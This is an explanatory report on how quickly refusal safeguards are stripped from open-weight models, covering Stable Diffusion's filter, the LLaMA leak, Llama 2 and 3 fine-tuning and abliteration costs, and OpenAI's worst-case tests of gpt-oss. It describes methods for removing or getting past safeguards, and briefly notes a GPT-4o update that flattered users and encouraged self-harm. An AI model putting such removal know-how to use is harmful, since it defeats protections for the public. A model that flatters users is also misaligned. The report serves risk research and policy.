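# How quickly safeguards are removed from open-weight AI models after release

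## Open weights, safeguards and what counts as removal

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it answers a question. In WYSU's public-radio report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Huo Jingnan compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI have all released open-weight models.

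Before publishing a model, developers typically train it to decline requests for help with harm, such as building a weapon or running a fraud. People outside the company then undo that training and post the altered copy, called a stripped model, for others to use. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original stripped models posted between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article by the head of Tech Against Terrorism, reports that some large models lost their safeguards within days of release. This delay matters to anyone deciding whether to publish a model, because a safeguard that lasts only a few days gives little support to the claim that the release is safe.

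### Why publication cannot be undone

The alternative to publishing a model is to serve it, which means keeping it on computers that the provider controls and letting users reach it only through an app or a programming interface, as with ChatGPT or Claude. The provider sees the traffic and can block a request, ban a customer, swap in a new version or switch the model off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

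Governments can also block access to a served model. US export controls blocked access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from mid-June 2026, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The model came back with a new filter against attempts to exploit software flaws (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*).

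None of this works on a file that other people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that users download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version but could not have made anybody switch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once the weights are released, the options to monitor use, control access, improve safeguards and withdraw the model are "lost permanently".

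A hosting site can still take a model down. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider this a significant barrier to casual users, though a determined user can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Such copies are common. 10a Labs found that other people repackage each original stripped model 2.4 times on average, mostly into compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. One account that had posted 936 of these repackaged models later disappeared from Hugging Face, and copies remain in circulation. The 2.4 average is rough because an AI classifier sorted the files in a single pass and nobody checked its precision against human judgement. Even if the true figure were half that, deleting the original would often leave a copy behind.

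The permanence is also part of the appeal, because no provider can change or retire the model. Users can also run it without sending their data to anyone. "Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source" because most developers who publish weights don't publish their training data or training code. The distinction matters little here, since a person needs only the weights to remove a safeguard.

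### Where a safeguard can sit

The simplest safeguard is a filter outside the model, a separate program that reads the request or the answer and blocks what looks dangerous. When a provider hosts the model, the filter runs on the provider's machines and the user can't reach it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone who downloads them can run the model without it. Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends them against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as parts that other companies can build into their own products. But there is no point in timing how long an outside filter survives on an open-weight model, since the user can stop using it at any time. 10a Labs therefore restrict their definition of removal to refusals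 that developers have trained into the weights.

Refusal training is that second kind of safeguard. After the main training run, which gives the model most of its knowledge, people rate its answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they rate well. Developers also collect prompts that have fooled the model and train it to refuse them. This training changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge intact. A user can't switch it off like a filter, but a user who holds the weights can change them again. AISI's researchers say that even methods designed to withstand tampering can be easily undone in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

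A developer can also filter the training data to try to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge. Someone who removes the refusals from such a model gets one that complies with harmful requests but lacks the knowledge to answer them. They then have to train it on the missing subject, which takes suitable data and some skill. Filtering appears to be the most robust of the available options. AISI, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that it was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added afterwards.

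That result doesn't hold in every case. Filtering seems to work when developers remove a whole field of science from the training data, but to work badly for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It also suits hacking poorly, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The details of the filtering probably matter a good deal too. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave gpt-oss both refusal training and training data filtered to remove hazardous biology, yet Casper and colleagues list it as a case where the filtering proved ineffective. They also hold that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them onerous.

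### Jailbreaks and lasting removal

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to answer something it would normally refuse, for instance by framing the request as role-play. It works on both served and open-weight models. It doesn't change the model, so the next user who asks plainly is still refused, and a provider who notices the trick can train or filter against it. Removal changes the weights themselves. Only one person has to do it, and everyone who downloads the result has a model that complies with plain requests and that no provider can patch. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a survey of 8,608 altered models on Hugging Face, makes the same distinction.

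Some cases are close to that line. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task when AISI tested its hacking skills, and the testers got past this by asking a few more times. The safeguard was weak, but nobody had removed it. Some providers also let customers retrain a hosted model through the provider's interface. Hadley cites an experiment in which retraining a commercial model this way, with ten examples and a few dollars, was enough to strip its safety behaviour. This changed the weights, so it was more than a jailbreak. But the provider still held the altered copy and could delete it, which makes it a different problem from a stripped file in public circulation.

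People who remove refusals from weights mostly use one of two methods. The first is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Companies routinely fine-tune models for harmless reasons, such as adapting them to legal drafting or a minority language. If the examples show a model complying with requests, the fine-tuned model becomes less likely to refuse but keeps most of its general ability. Even harmless examples sometimes weaken safeguards by accident.

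Abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", edits the weights directly, without retraining, so that the model stops refusing. It grew out of research into how refusal works. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tied refusal largely to one identifiable feature of a model's internal activity in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. By 2026, abliterated models outnumbered those made by other methods on Hugging Face, according to research that WYSU cites.

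### The removal interval

The removal interval is the time from the publication of a model's weights to the first public copy with its safeguards removed. People choose different start and end points, so the measured interval can change from a day to two months even when all the dates are correct.

In a hypothetical release, a developer announces a model on 1 March, makes it available through a hosted service on 5 March and publishes the weights on 19 March. On 20 March someone claims on social media to have removed the refusals, and on 22 March a downloadable copy of the modified model appears. On 9 April an independent group publishes a test confirming that the copy complies with harmful requests. By 30 April people with no technical background can install a compressed version on a laptop.

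| Clock stops at | Days since announcement (1 March) | Days since served access (5 March) | Days since weights (19 March) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claim (20 March) | 19 | 15 | 1 |
| First download (22 March) | 21 | 17 | 3 |
| First independent test (9 April) | 39 | 35 | 21 |
| Easy use by non-experts (30 April) | 60 | 56 | 42 |

By the definition above, the removal interval is three days.

The count starts when the weights are published because, barring theft or a leak, nobody outside the company can edit them before then. Counting from the announcement would include eighteen days when no one could attack the safeguards. A similar gap occurred in July 2026, when Moonshot AI served its Kimi K3 model for eleven days before publishing the weights. An earlier start date can be right for a different question, such as how long defenders had to study a model before copies without safeguards circulated.

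The date of removal is harder to establish than the date of release. Anyone can claim to have removed a model's safeguards, and the file may turn out to be broken or never appear. An independent test is much better evidence, but its date mostly reflects when a tester got round to it. It is probably best to use a test to confirm that a copy's safeguards are gone and then count the interval to the day that copy was uploaded. Without a test, the interval depends on the uploader's claim being true.

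Tests also show that "stripped" is a matter of degree. When Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 20 altered models, they complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models, so the altered models still refused about one request in five. In Hadley's pilot test of answers to terrorism-related requests, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100%. Researchers have not agreed on the compliance rate at which a copy counts as stripped, and a stricter threshold would lengthen some of the intervals between release and removal.

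The last row of the table may matter most to readers worried about amateurs. 10a Labs distinguish a "published" model from a "deployable" one, which somebody has compressed and put where people can install it easily. They found that the number of applications built on stripped models followed this second step more closely than the number of new stripped models. Download counts are a poor substitute for the date a model becomes deployable. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so one person who fetches the same model onto three machines counts three times, and the total doesn't show how many of those people were experts.

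The interval accounts only for public copies. If a capable group removed a model's safeguards earlier and kept quiet about it, the true time to first removal would be shorter than the measured one. A long interval may also just mean that nobody was interested enough to try.

### Compliance and competence

A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may still be unable to fulfil them. Hadley wants testers to score willingness and ability separately. Harm depends on uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the user could have got from other sources, and a confident but nonsensical answer gives none. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even after the company adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to test worst-case retraining, the model fell short of its "High" threshold for dangerous biological, chemical or cyber capability.

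Compliance rates can mislead when they are reported alone. Among the models stripped of their safeguards in Sokhansanj's tests, some with 14 billion weights complied at least as readily as ones with 70 billion. The tests measured little besides compliance, so this result doesn't show that the smaller models were equally dangerous.

Getting past a model's refusals sometimes also makes the model less capable. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that answers obtained by jailbreak can be much less accurate than a model's ordinary ones. That loss shrinks as models get stronger, according to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Neither study tested the stripped models that people share publicly, so both are only indirect evidence about those. Hadley notes measurable degradation in some stripped models, while the earlier work that Sokhansanj reviews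 found no substantial loss on general tests. These findings are compatible, since the damage presumably depends on the model and on how carefully someone removed its refusals. But it would be unwise to assume that a stripped copy is less capable than the original. It may even be more capable, because the same fine-tuning that removes refusals can also teach the model something new.

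## The first cases: Stable Diffusion and Llama, 2022 to 2024

Stable Diffusion is an AI model that turns a written description into a picture. Researchers at Runway and LMU Munich led its development, and Stability AI published the weights on 22 August 2022. Rivals such as OpenAI's DALL·E 2 ran only on their owners' servers, where the owner could block requests for images of nudity or celebrities. Stable Diffusion could run on many gaming computers because it needed about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory.

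On 10 August, Stability AI began giving Stable Diffusion's weights to researchers who asked for them, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, and twelve days later it released them to everyone. OpenAI had spread the release of its text model GPT-2 over about nine months in 2019. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, someone reportedly leaked Stable Diffusion on the message board 4chan before the public release date, and users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The database dates the incident to 17 August but relies on only one news report.

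### An image filter that users could switch off

The public version came with a filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a "Safety Classifier" included in the software by default, with settings that users can readily adjust, but it doesn't list what the filter blocks. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked that out from the code. After the model generates a picture, a second program turns it into a list of numbers that represents its content. The filter compares this list with stored lists for 17 concepts and blacks out the picture if it comes too close to any of them. If the picture resembles one of three further concepts, all depictions of children, the filter applies a stricter threshold.

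The developers had published the concepts only as numbers, which they said was meant to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, so the filter let through violence and gore, including violence against children. It also blocked harmless pictures, including 8 of 15 attempts to show Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden. Such errors gave people with no interest in pornography a reason to turn the filter off.

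In the week of Stable Diffusion's release, the blogger Andy Baio (2022) described its safety filter as "easily disabled" in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art*. The developers had added the filter to the code only three days before the public release, so if the Incident Database correctly dates the leak to 17 August, the leaked copies never had one.

Two days after the release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images made with Stable Diffusion. The OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022), an incident record from the same day, mentions fake celebrity nudes among the images people were sharing. The bans don't show how many of those users had disabled the filter, because Rando and colleagues could also get sexual images past it by rewording their requests. Most people probably did switch the filter off, since that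 was more reliable.

Stable Diffusion has no removal interval because its safety filter was a separate program, which users could remove without altering the weights. They could just as easily have removed a filter that also caught violence. Rando and colleagues thought developers would do better to remove sensitive material from the training data.

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the loose controls. In an interview that Baio quotes, he argued that the benefits far outweighed the harm and that people needed to get used to such models "because they're coming one way or another". He called OpenAI's restrictions on DALL·E 2 paternalistic. Baio, who distrusted OpenAI for other reasons, still found Stability AI's approach irresponsible by comparison.

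### Version 2 and the users' protest

Three months later, in November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0, for which it had removed sexual images from the training data so that the model would be worse at producing them. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Mostaque's explanation to users: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual.) A model that has learned to draw both can combine them, so Stability AI removed the sexual content.

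Many users were angry and accused the company of censorship, and one group planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Some of the anger was about version 2 being worse at drawing celebrities and imitating named artists, which Mostaque attributed to a change in the component that interprets the user's text. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that fear of lawsuits had played a part.

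Mostaque told critics that they could restore the sexual content themselves by fine-tuning. He argued that it is hard to remove what a model has learned and much easier to add to it, and he compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that users top as they like. Pornography, which anyone can collect from the internet, is probably much easier to add this way than specialised laboratory knowledge.

Version 2 also didn't affect the copies of version 1 that people had already downloaded. Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, says in its review *Stable Diffusion* that app builders can easily remove the protections added in a later update, from July 2023, or use an older version.

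### The LLaMA leak, March 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered it only to approved researchers. Meta said it was sharing the models because few researchers could afford to train or run models of this size, which held back work on their known faults, such as bias, toxicity and a tendency to produce misinformation.

The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March, a file containing the models appeared on BitTorrent, a network for sharing files directly between users, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the leak had surfaced on 4chan and that anyone could download the model and tamper with it.

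Histories of this subject often name LLaMA as the first language model whose safeguards were removed. The leak broke Meta's rule about who could have the weights, but it removed no safeguard from the model itself, because Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse harmful requests. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the leak as evidence that developers can't easily enforce such rules, and that a model meant for a limited group may in effect be available to everyone.

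People soon adapted the leaked model. One group fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight version on sexual material for role-play. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious services built on language models, found two services that used this fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning made the model more likely to produce sexual content, but it didn't have to overcome any resistance in the original.

### Meta's reasons and the senators' reply

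After the leak, Fortune reported that Meta would continue its open research practices. On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had weighed the risks.

The senators accepted much of the case for openness. They agreed that outside researchers can find and fix faults in a public model that they couldn't study in a closed one, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. But they objected to how Meta had released the model, arguing that it should have known the weights would spread and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the consequences. They also doubted that research was Meta's only motive, noting that its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial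 success.

The senators supported this by comparing LLaMA with ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone poses as a person's son and begs for money, but LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA also answered requests involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The senators asked Meta to explain by 15 June what it had done during training to prevent such abuse, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers.

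Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI at a time when Congress was prioritizing AI regulation.

Meta could answer part of this criticism by training its next model to refuse harmful requests. That would not address the senators' other worry, that nobody can take back an open model once bad actors have it.

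### Llama 2 and its refusal training

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, six weeks after the letter. This time it released the weights publicly, and it had trained the chat version, Llama 2-Chat, extensively to refuse harmful requests. Six weeks is too short for that training to have been a response to the senators.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, describes training it on safe example answers and on safety scores. Meta then had the model answer with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, and trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. When outside researchers later tested the largest version with 783 harmful requests, it refused 95% of them.

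Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that fine-tuning on a single graphics processor, for under $200, cut the refusal rate of Meta's 70-billion-weight model to about 1% without hurting its general performance. They point out that Meta's paper describes safety training and adversarial testing in detail but doesn't discuss the possibility of someone deliberately fine-tuning the safeguards away.

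The experiment doesn't give a removal interval, however, because the researchers kept the altered weights private. It shows that removal was cheap three months after release, and someone else could have done it much earlier.

The date of the first public uncensored Llama 2 is hard to determine. *Malla*, which appeared in January 2024, found an "uncensored" Llama 2 on Hugging Face and a chatbot service already using it, so the first uncensored version appeared within about six months of Llama 2's release. The actual time was probably much shorter, since someone had to make the model and build a service on it before the researchers could find and study that service.

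Even an exact upload date might not show how quickly safeguards were removed. Meta released Llama 2 as both a chat model and a base model, and the base model had been through the main training run but not refusal training. Someone could teach the base model to hold a conversation, using examples without refusals, and get an uncensored chatbot without removing any safeguard. A model labelled "uncensored" on a download page could be either one of these or a copy of Llama 2-Chat with its refusal training stripped out. The difference hardly matters to a user who wants a compliant model, but it matters to anyone measuring how long refusal training lasts. Publishing a base model without refusal training alongside a safe one also gives users a way around the refusals from the first day.

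By early 2024, supporters of open release were not relying on refusal training to last. Kapoor and colleagues, who include Joelle Pineau of Meta writing in a personal capacity, accept that users can fine-tune it away. They defend open models because openness lets more people decide what a model may say and permits research that a closed model's safeguards would block, such as simulating online behavior, including toxic speech.

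### Llama 3: twenty days and forty-five minutes

The case of Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, is better documented. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a report from Palisade Research, gives both how long it took for a public copy without safeguards to appear and how long the removal itself takes.

The first figure, 20 days, is how long it took for what Volkov calls a high-quality stripped copy of the 70-billion-weight model to become public. Its maker used abliteration, which was then a new technique. Cruder copies may have come sooner, in which case the removal interval as defined here would be shorter.

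The work itself took far less time. With standard fine-tuning methods and one data-centre graphics processor, Volkov removed the safeguards from the 70-billion-weight model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The 8-billion-weight model took 5 minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Newer methods cut the times to 30 minutes for the larger model and 1 minute for the smaller one. The smaller model's safeguards could also be removed in half an hour on free cloud hardware.

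Twenty days is about 640 times as long as 45 minutes, so computing time explains almost none of the delay before the public copy. People presumably spent the rest learning the new technique, checking the result and deciding to do the work. These factors depend on the people involved and can change quickly, so a safety case that relied on the 20 days would have to assume that nobody would work faster.

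The 45 minutes covers only the processor's time, not the skilled work that came before it. Volkov trained on examples that Palisade had put together for earlier projects, whereas the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2 included making their training examples as well as renting the processor. So the fall from $200 to $2.50 in under a year is partly due to a difference in what the researchers counted.

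Even so, safeguard removal clearly became faster. Volkov estimates that it took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and attributes the drop to better algorithms. The models also changed over those years, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the drop is so large that it would remain even after a substantial correction.

Volkov's changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can apply to the model. For them, removing the safeguards takes roughly as long as downloading the file.

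The evidence on quality is thinner. The stripped models did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice exams, and they complied with harmful requests about as often as models under the best jailbreaks then known. But Volkov warns that the compliance score doesn't measure how good the answers are. The harmful answers looked reasonable on an informal reading, and Volkov left a proper measurement to a later version.

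### Llama 3.3 in 2026

Lermen and Volkov were specialists, but in May 2026 journalists at the Financial Times also removed the safeguards from a Llama model. They used a free automated tool on Llama 3.3, which Meta had released in December 2024, and it took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the report. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing safeguards had once taken a more informed and persistent person and was now much easier for the average person.

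The ten minutes is how long the work took. It doesn't show how soon after release the first stripped Llama 3.3 appeared, since the model was almost a year and a half old by then. The test also shows little about danger. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin, but that figure is in ordinary reference works. The answer is therefore evidence that the model no longer refuses such questions, not that it makes harm easier to cause.

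Altered Llama models are clearly in demand. Llama accounts for 52% of the Western-made models that 10a Labs found in uncensored form and could trace to a family. Meta declined to comment on the Financial Times test. A person close to the company told the newspaper that Meta assesses what its open models can do before releasing them, and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. If so, the decision depends more on a model's abilities than on its refusals, though how much more depends largely on whether Meta would count refusal training as a mitigation.

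## gpt-oss, 2025: a model tested without its safeguards before release

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that refusal training would not stop a determined attacker. Its researchers expected people to remove the model's safeguards, so they removed them first and measured what the model could then do.

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single data-centre processor. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion and can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

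As released, both models refused about as reliably as o4-mini, which OpenAI runs on its own servers. In OpenAI's standard tests of forbidden requests, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers at least 96% of the time in every category. It did worse in longer and less obvious conversations, where the figure for non-violent crime was 69%.

OpenAI's researchers thought it was a mistake to publish refusal figures like these as evidence that an open-weight model is safe, as developers often do, because the figures describe the model as released and an attacker would use an altered version. They published their alternative, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, on the same day as the weights.

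### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. The researchers then took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss-120b further, using the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

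OpenAI's researchers first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a test of general science questions. The researchers then went beyond removing refusals and trained the model to be better at biology and hacking. They left out the third danger the company tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because they thought gpt-oss was too far from a worrying level for some extra training to matter.

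OpenAI calls the worrying level of capability "High". In biology, a model reaches it by giving a novice meaningful uplift towards making a known biological threat. The test simulates an expert attacker, who can do the training and share the resulting model with everyone else, including novices.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares the altered model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, leading Chinese open-weight models that show what people could already download. It also compares the altered model with o3, an OpenAI model available only as a service, which the company had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what someone could get from a served model by jailbreaking it.

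### Biology

The main biology tests covered long written questions about making a biological threat, practical knowledge that is rarely written down, and finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Two tests covered this last skill. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that aren't online, written by scientists from their own laboratory work.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
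|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Practical knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median) | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The released model scored zero on the long written questions because it refused to answer them, while the altered model beat the experts. Some of the improvement across the biology tests came from new skill, but the researchers attribute most of it to removing the refusals and letting the model search the web. An ordinary copy with its refusals removed and a search tool connected would therefore probably get much of the same benefit without a million-dollar budget.

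SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. In its wider assessment, SecureBio found that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

Sources differ slightly on the results of the practical-knowledge test. The study puts the altered model one point ahead of o3, while the model card puts o3 first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3. The study tested a near-final version of the model and the card used the released version, which may explain the difference. A gap of about a point is too small to matter much.

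### Hacking

The hacking tests were mostly "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into software to find a hidden string of text. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 of the easier challenges and tested it on professional-level ones. It scored 3 points below o3, and its gain over the unaltered model was within the margin of error. They also ran tests on five simulated computer networks, where no model completed an attack unaided.

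Removing refusals made no difference here, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It failed because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Extra training on hacking did little to fix these general faults, but a better general-purpose model would have fewer of them, so the result is weak evidence about the open models that came later.

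An attacker can also keep trying. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Making that many attempts may be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own machines, but it is much less attractive against a live system, where hundreds of failures could draw attention.

### The filtered training data

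OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data with the filters it had built for GPT-4o, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also cut several biology datasets by about half.

To test whether the cut to gpt-oss's training data had worked, the researchers removed the refusals from o4-mini in the same way. OpenAI hadn't made the same cut for o4-mini, so the researchers expected it to do better than gpt-oss at biology, but the two performed about equally. The researchers concluded that the cut had no substantial effect and suggested that an attacker might not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology.

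That seems reasonable for the datasets that OpenAI halved. The comparison is weaker evidence about the hazardous material that the filters removed, because it tested the halving. The researchers say that restoring the filtered documents could make the model more capable, but they didn't try it. So this experiment alone can't settle whether Casper and colleagues were right to call the filtering ineffective.

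### The decision and its reviewers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High even after the extra training. The company also argued that release would add little to what was already available, because on most of the biology tests at least one existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The researchers accepted that the model might add a small amount of new biological capability. They called their results noisy and warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large increase.

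Three outside reviewers commented on the method before release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. Among other changes, it added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, built TroubleshootingBench and reported more clearly when a model had failed because it refused.

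METR (2025) made 17 of those recommendations. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, let OpenAI review its account before publication and removed one reference at the company's request. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, so its review isn't an endorsement of the release.

METR considered five of its six most urgent requests met. The remaining one was for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share them. This is a serious gap because the argument for release depends on the altered model falling below High. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, which tests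 the ability to spot errors in published procedures. The judgement that o3 was below High, and therefore the judgement about gpt-oss, may have depended heavily on that one test.

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal. TroubleshootingBench now provides some support, since o3 and gpt-oss also fell short of the expert mark on that test. But outsiders still can't tell how much better gpt-oss would have had to do for OpenAI to hold it back.

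### The first stripped copies

As OpenAI expected, the model's safeguards were removed. PromptLayer's catalogue of Hugging Face models lists an abliterated gpt-oss-20b created on 6 August 2025, one day after OpenAI published the weights. It also lists a second uploader's repackaged version of that copy, dated 7 August.

Someone therefore removed the safeguards from gpt-oss-20b about a day after its release, assuming that the copy did what its label claimed. The creation date shows when the model's page was opened, so the working file may have been uploaded slightly later, though the second uploader's page suggests that it wasn't much later. The repackaged version has been downloaded about 52,000 times, compared with about 37,000 for the original stripped copy.

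The uploader's experience probably explains much of the speed. 10a Labs attribute 192 original stripped models to the same account, up to March 2026, and note that before November 2025, removing a model's refusals required working knowledge of its internals. The one-day interval therefore shows how quickly a practised specialist could work in August 2025, and a beginner would presumably have taken longer.

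A better-documented alteration followed within two weeks of the release. Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, wanted to turn gpt-oss-20b back into a base model, which only continues the text it is given. OpenAI hadn't released one for gpt-oss, as Meta had for Llama 2. Morris told VentureBeat (2025) that prompts alone hadn't worked, and that fine-tuning on ordinary web text took four days on eight data-centre processors.

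Morris's model would produce instructions for building a weapon or planning a crime, which the original would refuse to do. It kept some of the old training and sometimes still behaved like a polite assistant when a prompt was laid out as a conversation. It could still do reasoning tasks, though somewhat less well. These observations come from Morris's own short tests, which didn't measure how often the model complied with harmful requests or how useful its answers were.

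There is even less evidence about the 6 August copy. Its catalogue entry gives no refusal rate and no test of ability. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) compares safety scores for gpt-oss-20b under several kinds of attack, but the researchers ran those attacks themselves and didn't test the copies in circulation. The fullest measurements of a gpt-oss model that doesn't refuse are probably still OpenAI's, which cover a version of the larger model that the company never released.

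### Had OpenAI already run the test that Hadley wanted?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI removed the model's refusals, and it published the results with the weights. It reported that almost no refusals remained and that the model kept its general ability. Eleven months later, in July 2026, Hadley proposed that any developer publishing the weights of an advanced model should first try to remove its guardrails and publish the results. He wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release that had done so, which, taken literally, overlooks gpt-oss.

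Hadley has a stronger case if the test is supposed to measure resistance to removal. OpenAI showed that a very capable attacker can remove the refusals, which few people doubted. It didn't report how little time or money an attacker would need, or whether abliteration would have worked as well as its own method. When reviewers asked about cheaper attackers, OpenAI clarified its assumptions but left cost estimates for later. The study didn't help readers predict that a copy with the refusals removed would appear the next day.

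The study also covers only some of the harms that worry Hadley. He wants separate tests for terrorism, including how much a model helps with planning and avoiding detection. OpenAI tested for severe biological and cyber harm, but a model can fall well short of High in both and still be useful to a fraudster or a violent extremist. Refusals may have done more to prevent those uses, and the study doesn't estimate what happens without them.

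OpenAI's worst-case training also left out gpt-oss-20b, the model whose safeguards someone removed within a day. It is the weaker of the two models and probably less dangerous in biology and hacking, so the omission matters little for OpenAI's conclusion. The omission matters more for everyday misuse, because the smaller model is the one people can run at home.

### What the result depends on

The advantage of OpenAI's method over relying on refusal rates is that the release decision doesn't depend on how long refusals last. If the company's altered model was about as dangerous as anyone could make gpt-oss, the copy that appeared on 6 August didn't weaken the case for release, and wouldn't have done so even if it had appeared within an hour.

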